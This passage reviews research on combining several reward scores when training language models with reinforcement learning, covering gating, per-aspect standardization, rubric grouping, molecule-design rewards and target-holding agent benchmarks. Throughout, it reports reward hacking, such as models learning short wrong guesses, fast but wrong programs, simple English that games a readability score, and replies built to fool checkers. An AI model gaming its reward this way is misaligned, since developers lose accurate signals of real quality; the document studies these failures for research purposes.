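Li and colleagues also analyzed a version of their simplified model where no reply can be both correct and short. They calculated that if real attempts succeed 20% of the time or less, guesses win even when brevity has a thousandth of the weight of correctness. Without the division, real attempts would win whenever the ratio of brevity's weight to correctness's weight was below their success rate. In training, the researchers tried GRPO without the division only with equal weights, and it collapsed too. They did not test it with a small weight on brevity.

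### Aspects that conflict

Another test replaced the brevity score with a faulty one that rewarded any negative final answer. The correct answer was negative in only about 5% of problems, so the faulty score nearly always conflicted with the correctness score.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B: solved within four tries | Qwen3-1.7B: negative answers | Qwen3-4B: solved within four tries | Qwen3-4B: negative answers |
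|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 4% | 0.634 | 4% |
| Sum | 0.026 | 100% | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.040 | 100% | 0.616 | 4% |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 4% | 0.051 | 76% |
| Gate on correctness | 0.494 | 3% | 0.632 | 4% |

Weights that were safe for the larger model caused the smaller one to collapse. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the faulty score with the smaller model, and lower weights only delayed the collapse.

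The minimum is zero for every reply to the 95% of problems whose correct answer isn't negative, so the model learns nothing from those problems. In the remaining 5%, the correct answer is always negative. Training can therefore strengthen a habit of answering with negative numbers, and no problem penalizes that habit, which probably explains why the larger model collapsed. One bad requirement in an all-must-pass rule can spoil the whole reward.

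Li and colleagues also trained models to write programs, using 3,741 problems for training and 185 for testing. The second score rewarded programs that used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time. When they summed the two scores, Qwen3-4B learned to write fast programs that gave wrong answers, and the share of problems it solved within four tries fell to 0.350, below the starting model's 0.459. With the gate, that share reached 0.595, about the same as with correctness alone, and the programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the sum produced programs that exited immediately, while the gate again had almost no effect on correctness. They did not try the minimum on programs.

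A short trial run can miss this kind of failure. With the faulty negative-answer score, Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on the sum matched the correctness-only model for most of the run, but its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the correctness-only model.

Ignoring the secondary scores some of the time doesn't reliably help either. Rubric Dropout, a 2026 method, randomly leaves out some criteria during training. In Li and colleagues' version, each group had a 50% chance of counting only correctness. When they combined rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, Qwen3-4B had a final accuracy of 0.018 under both Rubric Dropout and the plain sum. With the gate it reached 0.452, compared with 0.503 for correctness alone.

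### Putting aspects on the same scale

An aspect can also dominate because its scores vary more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that under standard GRPO, if two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Training therefore almost ignores the first score. Its method, like GDPO, standardizes the scores separately within the group before adding them together, which makes both correlations 0.71.

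The MO-GRPO paper tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under standard GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to answer in simple English, which scored high on readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69, accuracy was 0.66, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations in 68.8% of comparisons.

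A single firm requirement made standard GRPO work about as well as MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after standard GRPO, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The researchers then added a large penalty for using the wrong language, which acts much like a veto. With the penalty, only 1.2% of standard GRPO's outputs were in the wrong language, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate with the same penalty was 74.0%.

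Ichihara and colleagues also used a length score that closely resembles a desirability function with an acceptable range. A reply gets the full score of 1 if its length is within 10% of a reference reply's, and a lower score the further it falls outside that range in either direction. With a 200-token reference, a nine-token reply would score 0.05. They added this score to one from a reward model that tends to prefer long replies. Under standard GRPO, the reward model's score for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 5.55 to 5.81, while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The range did little to keep replies near the reference length because the reward model's score could outweigh the length score in the sum. MO-GRPO raised the length score slightly, to 0.44, but the reward model's score ended at 5.51, so both scores stayed close to where they started.

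Putting aspects on equal scales doesn't help when one is easier to satisfy. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, MO-GRPO solved only 21.7% of the problems. Standardizing each aspect separately can even make things worse. Suppose four of eight replies are correct but long, three are wrong and long, and one is a short wrong guess. The plain sum gives the guess and the correct replies the same advantage. After separate standardization, the guess gets −1 for correctness and +2.65 for brevity, a total of 1.65, while each correct reply gets +1 and −0.38, a total of 0.62. Rare successes get large standardized scores, so the first short guess gets the largest advantage in the group.

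### Grouping the criteria of a rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how medical advice changes when the reward is the sum of scores on a rubric's criteria. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and is much easier to produce.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that practising physicians agreed on, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. A language model scored both, so neither is a direct clinical judgement.

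| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same sum, with shorter replies | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must pass together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |
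| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Length was not the main cause, since a version with replies 42% shorter did no better.

In an all-must-pass group, the benefit of improving one criterion depends on how likely the others are to pass. If criteria pass independently, the benefit of making one more likely to pass is the group's weight multiplied by the chance that all the others pass. In a group of three with a total weight of 3, that benefit is 0.54 if the others pass 90% and 20% of the time, and 2.43 if both pass 90% of the time. If the criteria were summed with a weight of 1 each, it would be 1 in both cases. The model therefore gains little from satisfying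 easy criteria in a group that it will probably fail.

The researchers confirmed the difference before training by editing 300 of the starting model's answers. Merely naming a checklist item raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the summed reward, but it lowered the grouped reward by 5.8 points because each group in the rewritten rubric ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that fails the whole group whatever else the reply contains.

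This is good evidence that compensation causes part of the damage, because the simplest version of grouping kept every criterion word for word. But that version recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and every reinforcement-learning reward in the table left the model well below its starting point. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward. The rewritten groups mainly slowed the decline. When the training was repeated, appropriateness with these groups was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end, compared with 35.9 and 23.8 for the sum.

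Partial credit within each group worked about as well as a strict veto. Putting everything into one group gave the same appropriateness but lower coverage, and in about two thirds of the sampled sets of replies, every reply earned the same reward.

The benefit also varies by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In writing, the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so there was no collapse to prevent.

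### Shifting weight to unmet criteria

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* still adds up the aspects but moves weight away from those close to their maximum. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, do much the same with rubric criteria. They estimate how far a group of replies satisfies each criterion, counting the better replies more heavily. If this estimate is P, on a scale from 0 to 1, they multiply the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)² and then rescale to keep the total weight the same. A criterion at 0.5 keeps 25 times as much of its weight as one at 0.9.

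They compared this with a weighted sum, a rule based on the lowest criterion score, and a gate that vetoes replies that break hard rules. The table gives each model's average score across six benchmarks covering writing, conversation, science and health.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Gate on hard rules | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
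| Lowest criterion score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Here the gate and the lowest-score rule both did worse than an ordinary sum on all three models. One likely reason is noise. Suppose a judge scores ten equally good criteria with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The error in the average score then has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the error in the lowest score. The lowest score also doesn't reflect improvements on the other criteria, while these benchmarks reward general quality.

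Focal Reward's gains came mostly on hard criteria. For Qwen2.5-7B on general tasks, the share of replies that passed hard criteria rose from 39.2% with the sum to 47.4% with Focal Reward, while the share that passed easy criteria stayed at about 88%. The weights have to keep changing. When Huang and colleagues froze them at their initial values, the average score on the four general benchmarks was 46.0, no better than the 46.1 for equal weights.

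Focal Reward has no veto and no level it treats as good enough. It also doesn't distinguish a neglected aspect from a bad one. In Li and colleagues' negative-answer test, the faulty score started near zero, so Focal Reward would have treated it as something to improve. The score's weight would fall once the model gave only negative answers, but the brevity weight in the constrained method also fell to zero, and that model never recovered.

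### What a gate depends on

The gate's partial reward helped Qwen3-4B learn to solve problems before it learned to be brief, and the engineers' formula has no equivalent. However, the gate requires someone to choose a main aspect, and the check on that aspect has to be reliable, because any reply that wrongly passes it also becomes eligible for the rest of the reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a gate for tasks that combine images and text. Each rubric labels some criteria as essential. If a reply fails one of these, or only partly meets two, its reward is zero. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of its scores on all criteria. With this approach, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 77.7 to 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for a reward based only on the final answer. The comparison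 doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the researchers also changed the criteria, how they were checked and how scores were scaled.

Scaling scores within a group of replies can undermine a gate. Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores so that small differences between replies count for more. Without a limit, the best of eight failing replies could get a full pass, so they cap the stretched score at 0.5 when every reply in the group falls short. Under their formula, the best of those replies can still get exactly 0.5, which counts as partly meeting the criterion. That reply then passes the gate if it fully meets all the other essential criteria.

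They put most of their effort into the checks. Where possible, a language model only extracts a value from the reply, without seeing the correct one, and an ordinary program compares the two. On replies designed to fool the checker, this method still gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time. The rate was 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the language model could see the correct value. Errors of this size matter more in a gate than in a one-off evaluation, because a model in training can find and repeat whatever gets through.

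Li and colleagues suggest a way to choose the main aspect when it isn't obvious. They train a separate copy of the model on each aspect for 300 steps and pick the aspect whose copy moves least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token in the copy's own replies. They reason that training on an exploitable score pulls the model towards replies it would almost never have written. In all eight combinations of model and task that they report in detail, the secondary aspect's copy moved at least 2.8 times as far, so the method picked correctness. But a small movement doesn't prove that a score is trustworthy. The method could instead choose an aspect that the starting model already satisfies, such as politeness, because training on it would hardly move the model.

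A single gate is also suited only to cases where one aspect has priority. If a medical assistant must be both accurate and safe, a developer could require both before counting anything else, but the main part of the reward would again be an all-must-pass rule. That rule would work only if the starting model already gave answers that were both accurate and safe often enough for training to reinforce them.

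## Evidence from molecule design and simulated agents

Strict limits failed in Li and colleagues' brevity test largely because hardly any early replies met both. Drug designers have a similar problem, since few molecules are good in every respect, but they often score each property on a smooth curve that never reaches zero. Some have also trained language models on the geometric mean of such scores. Other researchers have studied agents that must keep a quantity within a range over many steps, which tests whether a system can hold a target.

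### Drug-likeness as an overall desirability

In 2012, Bickerton and colleagues used desirability functions to measure how closely a molecule resembles existing medicines. Their quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED) runs from 0 to 1. *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites* lists its eight ingredients: molecular weight, the preference for oil over water, the numbers of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors, polar surface area, rotatable bonds, aromatic rings, and structural alerts, which are fragments that chemists try to avoid. Each property gets a desirability d and a weight w, and QED is the weighted geometric mean:

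QED = exp((w₁ ln d₁ + … + w₈ ln d₈) / (w₁ + … + w₈))

The limits can be set from data instead of by hand. *QEX*, which adapts the score to drugs that act on a particular protein, describes how. Chemists draw a histogram of each property across a set of known compounds, then fit a curve to it that rises along one S-curve and falls along another. The more common a value is among the known compounds, the higher it scores. The adapted score was better than the original at picking out compounds that act on a specific protein, so the right range depends on what the molecule is for.

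When a geometric mean combines eight properties, one low score reduces it only moderately. If seven properties score 1 and the eighth scores 0.1, QED with equal weights is still 0.75. With only two properties, scoring 1 and 0.1, the overall desirability would be 0.32. *Challenges in natural product-based drug discovery assisted with in silico-based methods* describes this tolerance as an advantage, because a molecule can have one poor property and still make a good drug. It would be a disadvantage for a developer who wants a firm limit on harmful replies, because adding more aspects to the geometric mean weakens that limit unless the harm score can reach zero.

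Registered anti-malarial drugs have an average QED of only 0.602, according to *Prioritization of anti-malarial hits from nature*, so a high QED is also not the same as a good drug. A generator that pushes QED towards 1 goes well beyond a level that has been good enough in practice.

Some generators also lose part of the protection when they combine QED with other scores. In *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites*, some runs used the arithmetic mean of QED and a score for how well the molecule fits a protein as the total reward, so a good fit could make up for a low QED.

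### Training a language model on a geometric mean

C-MORAL is by Gao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon (not the Gao who measured over-optimization in 2022). Its language model takes a molecule written as a line of text, along with a list of properties to change and the level each should reach, and outputs a modified molecule. Properties that fall short must improve by a set margin, while those already acceptable must stay within the same margin of their original value. The new molecule should also resemble the original.

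The margins are 0.1 or 0.2 for most properties and 1.0 for penalized logP, a measure of oiliness with a wider range. Gao and colleagues say they chose the margins to match the known error of the program that predicts each property. This is a sensible way to set an acceptable range, and it avoids the problem noisy measurements caused in the tyre example.

They justify the geometric mean by arguing that drug properties typically trade off along a curve that bends inwards, though they don't measure the curve. On such a curve, a sum favours the extremes, while a product favours the middle.

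Training started from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B that other researchers had already trained on examples of the task. It used GRPO with groups of four molecules and a KL penalty. Each of the ten tasks had three to five properties and 500 test molecules. A molecule counts as a success if every poor property improves by its margin and every acceptable one stays within its margin. Strict success requires all the properties to reach fixed levels, such as 0.9 for QED, which the average anti-malarial drug would miss.

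With the geometric mean, the success rate rose on all ten tasks for both models. Mistral's average rose from 33.7% to 48.9% on five tasks similar to those in its earlier training, and from 24.4% to 39.5% on five less familiar ones. The second increase is little evidence about generalization, because the 100,000 molecules used for GRPO included 10,000 for each of the ten tasks. On the hardest task, the success rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.4%, or from 7 molecules in 500 to 17.

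### Which part of the reward helped

The researchers also trained Mistral with parts of the reward removed. The table gives averages for the five familiar tasks. The GDPO variant standardizes each property separately within the group. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training method | How it combines the properties | S-curves | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
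| GRPO | Arithmetic mean | No | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean | No | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean | Yes | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO | Arithmetic mean | No | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO | Smooth minimum | No | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO | Smooth minimum | Yes | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse. Training on the geometric mean instead improved it, and adding S-curves increased the gain by about nine percentage points. This is the best available evidence that the engineers' way of combining scores can work as a reward for a language model.

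Differences in scale might explain part of the first improvement. Without S-curves, penalized logP can vary by whole points while most other properties vary by tenths, so it could dominate an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean avoids this problem because multiplying one property by ten multiplies every molecule's reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels. But the arithmetic mean did even worse with GDPO, which removes differences in scale before combining the properties. Scale therefore can't be the whole explanation, and limiting compensation between properties probably helped too.

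The table has no row for the arithmetic mean of scores transformed by the S-curves. That mean corresponds to the capped sum in the tyre example, and switching to it would be the simplest change a developer could make to an existing weighted sum. Without that row, readers can't tell whether the S-curves alone would have been enough.

The similarity column shows what happened to an aspect that the published reward formula leaves out. A program calculates similarity exactly from the two structures, so the model can't raise it by exploiting a predictor's errors. Similarity fell from 0.58 to 0.35 under the arithmetic mean and stayed level under the geometric mean. Gao and colleagues wanted at least 0.60, and their average fell just short. In the one example they discuss in detail, the GRPO model rebuilt much of the molecule, while the GDPO model made smaller edits.

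If S-curves act as ceilings, they should raise the number of successes and reduce needless improvement beyond the target. When the researchers added them, the average relative improvement fell from 108.4 to 96.1 under GRPO but rose slightly under GDPO. This measure varies too much between tasks to settle whether S-curves act as ceilings. In the final GRPO run, two of the five tasks averaged above 230 and the other three below 4, so the first two determine almost the whole average.

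The geometric mean still lets high scores on some properties partly compensate for a low score on another. Suppose five properties all need to improve, and each is scored with an S-curve whose steepness is 5 divided by the margin. A molecule that just reaches all five targets scores 0.5 on each and 0.5 overall. One that makes only 40% of the required improvement on one property, but is far past its target on the other four, scores 0.54 overall. Training would favour the second molecule, although it fails the task.

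### What a bounded score leaves open

C-MORAL can't show whether its reward prevents over-optimization, because the same programs predict the properties in training and in the final test. If the model had learned to generate molecules that those programs score too highly, its success rate would have gone up. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating their results with a separate reward model. For molecules, the equivalent would be an independent predictor or a laboratory measurement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors may not predict true quality accurately.

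The test also gives each model 20 attempts per molecule. From the candidates that meet all the conditions, it keeps the one with the largest predicted improvement, so the final selection still maximizes even though the method was designed to reward only what is needed. If prediction errors gave each unsuitable molecule an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass 64% of the time. The starting model also gets 20 attempts, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates themselves may be too high.

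S-curves don't correct for a faulty predictor, because a molecule whose predicted score is wrongly close to 1 still gets nearly the full reward for that property. An all-must-pass rule, such as the geometric mean, may increase the incentive to exploit the error. Suppose three properties score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the last is hard to improve but easy to fake. Faking a score of 0.9 raises the arithmetic mean by 0.27 and the geometric mean by 0.47. A rule that focuses training on the weakest aspect therefore also strengthens the incentive to exploit that aspect's predictor, even if the predictor is unreliable.

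C-MORAL uses the same kind of model and optimizer as many assistants, and differs mainly in what it scores. Its replies are single molecules of at most 100 tokens, chemists have some idea of the level needed for each property, and the starting model succeeded about a third of the time. An assistant's helpfulness has no accepted threshold, and its reward model can score wordy or flattering replies too highly. The results are a good reason to try shaped scores and a geometric mean on an assistant, particularly one that already does reasonably well on every aspect.

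### Agents that must keep a level within range

Living things have to keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within limits, a process called *homeostasis*. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of tests for AI agents based on this idea. An agent moves around a small grid that contains food and, in some tests, drink or gold. In the homeostasis tests, the agent has a two-sided target for food and loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high.

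The November 2025 version compares deep Q-networks (DQN), PPO and A2C, three standard learning algorithms. Each trained for about a million steps and had 100 trials, with three network designs per algorithm. Pihlakas also ran a single trial per task with GPT-4o mini, which learned only from the messages it had seen. A program with handwritten rules shows roughly what a competent agent can score. In the results below, the grid layout changed between episodes.

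| Task | Random moves | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no upper limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food within a range | −90.8 | −91.6 to −90.7 | −92.4 to −92.3 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink within ranges | −181.8 | −184.4 to −182.1 | −184.6 to −184.5 | −184.6 to −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, plus gold | −177.3 | −183.0 to −174.8 | −183.5 to −182.9 | −183.5 to −183.1 | −169.1 | 16.7 |

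DQN matched the handwritten rules when more food was always better, so it could clearly find food. When food had an upper limit, DQN did no better than moving at random. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, and the best DQN design still scored −72.9.

GPT-4o mini and two of the A2C designs most likely starved, rather than overeating because they default to maximization. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with food alone and exactly twice that, −185.50, with food and drink. The two A2C designs got the same pair of scores when the layout was fixed. An agent that overeats should score differently depending on how long it takes to reach the food, while one that never eats or drinks would score the same in every layout, and twice as badly with two needs. GPT-4o mini's score with gold also fits this explanation. It is about 16 points higher than −185.50, as if the model had collected gold and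 ignored both needs.

The tests show that putting a range into the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to stay in it, even when a short list of rules is enough to keep it there. They are weak evidence about runaway maximization, and they differ greatly from training an assistant, because the DQN, PPO and A2C agents were small networks trained from scratch. Pihlakas saw DQN agents do very well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. This pattern may carry over to assistants, and an average score can easily hide the failures.

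### Language models given a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the grid, so a language model only has to name an amount at each step. In the simplest task, the model reads a level and its distance from the target, then chooses how much to consume. Random changes lower the level by about one unit per step on average. The model earns one point per unit consumed, but if the level is more than 10 units from the target, it loses 10 points for every unit of distance. Going from 10 units above the target to 11 therefore earns one point and loses 110. A harder version has two levels that don't affect each other.

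The researchers ran ten trials of 100 steps with each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Neither model was trained on the task. The researchers gave them the full history of their choices and rewards, with a separate reward for each part of the task instead of one total.

Both models mostly stayed near the target when they had one level to manage, but with two they often started well and then pushed one level far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of the second resource by five units at a time, reaching 325 units by step 99. That resource's level was then 10,984 above its target, which carries a penalty of about 110,000 points in a single step. The model kept the other level within its permitted band for nearly all of this time.

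In a related task, two quantities had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns, so splitting ten units evenly at each step earned the most. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first quantity from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the paper's formulas, this harvest earned about 254 points, compared with 337 for an even final split, and the penalties for imbalance were about 21,400 points. A sentence in the prompt recommending balance helped, but GPT-4o mini still ended up concentrating on one quantity in at least one trial.

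The researchers publish annotated examples and raw logs but no failure rate, so it is unclear how often this happened. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a separate post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averages would hide the pattern because failures start at different steps and either quantity can run away. That is a good reason to print examples, but a count of failed trials would have avoided both problems. They report that some trials succeeded to the end and that models seldom recovered once they had gone wrong.

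The task partly explains that lack of recovery. The model can add to a level but not subtract from it, so after overshooting it can only wait for the level to fall. In another GPT-4o mini trial, the level was 37 units above its target at step 51, and about 27 steps of consuming nothing would have brought it back within range. The model kept consuming, and the level ended the trial 227 units above the target.

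These failures look like over-optimization, but a model that over-optimizes gets a high proxy reward, whereas these models were losing enormous amounts of reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent choices, fall back on maximization when uncertain, or have learned to treat aspects as interchangeable because developers trained them on weighted sums. The steady rise of five units at a time fits the first explanation well, since language models learn to continue number sequences before any reward training. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" but no plain instruction to keep each level near its target.

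If weighted sums cause the problem, training on rewards with diminishing returns or two-sided targets should help. The researchers propose this but haven't tested it. BioBlue shows that a model can understand a target and still drift away from it, so describing a target in a prompt doesn't reliably bound what the model does. It doesn't show what happens when the target is in the training reward. Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to meet a requested length, and the models came close to it in mathematics, but each test involved one quantity and one reply. Nobody appears to have trained a language model to hold two quantities steady over a hundred steps. Both models in BioBlue are also long out of date, and newer ones may do better.

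The setting most resembles an assistant working as an agent, such as one that manages stock or a budget over many steps. It provides little evidence about whether a capped reward improves single replies.

### Learning to hit an aspiration

The shopping robot in Dima and colleagues' example could meet its aspiration because it already knew what each action would lead to. Other trials have used modified versions of Q-learning to test whether an agent can learn this for itself. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the total future reward that follows each action, called Q, and chooses the action with the highest Q. DQN does the same with a neural network. An aspiration-based agent instead chooses actions at random, with probabilities that make the average Q equal to its aspiration.

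The researchers first fixed a setting λ between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent aims for a value that is a fraction λ of the way from the worst action's value to the best action's. It maximizes at λ = 1 and minimizes at λ = 0. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks from the same few options and its choices don't change what comes next, λ = 0.5 gives a total halfway between the two extremes. When choices affect later options, the total may not rise in a straight line with λ. In one simple example the average total is 20λ², so λ = 0.5 gives 5 out of a possible 20. A developer therefore needs to know how the environment works to pick the λ that gives a particular total.

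They then gave the agent a total to reach and looked for a way to pass it from one step to the next. The obvious method subtracts each reward from what remains, but it fails if the agent happens to overshoot its goal. For example, an agent with an aspiration of 10 might get 15 from its first action half the time and 1 otherwise. If it gets 1, it can collect the missing 9, but if it gets 15, it can't bring the total back down, so its average total is 12.5. The alternative is to rescale the aspiration at every step so that it stays within reach, as the shopping robot does.

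Rescaling worked in bandit problems but was less stable than plain subtraction, and the method fell short in more complex settings. The main reason is that it needs much better estimates than maximization does. Suppose two actions have true values of 3 and 6, but the agent estimates them at 1 and 2. A maximizer still picks the better action because the estimates are in the right order. If the agent has an aspiration of 4.5, both estimates are below it, so the agent picks the better action every time and gets 6. An agent with an aspiration therefore behaves like a maximizer while its estimates are too low. This happened early in training, when agents overshot whatever aspiration they had. In the bandit runs, they later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode.

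Rescaling also depends on three sets of estimates, for the agent's own behaviour and for an upper and a lower bound, and errors in one can cause errors in the others. Training the two bounds separately helped. After a million steps, rescaling matched subtraction in the bandit problem and a simple boat race, but it still did poorly in an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit. The researchers suspect, but didn't check, that the lower-bound agent spent its training stuck in a corner while the upper-bound agent headed for the exit, so neither had good estimates for the places in between.

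None of these trials had a flawed proxy reward, so they test whether an agent can meet a target but not whether using one protects against such flaws. The difficulty with estimates doesn't arise when a language model has a target for each reply, because the training program scores the finished reply and nothing has to be predicted. The difficulty would arise for an assistant that has to keep a running total, such as money spent or messages sent, close to a set amount over a long task.
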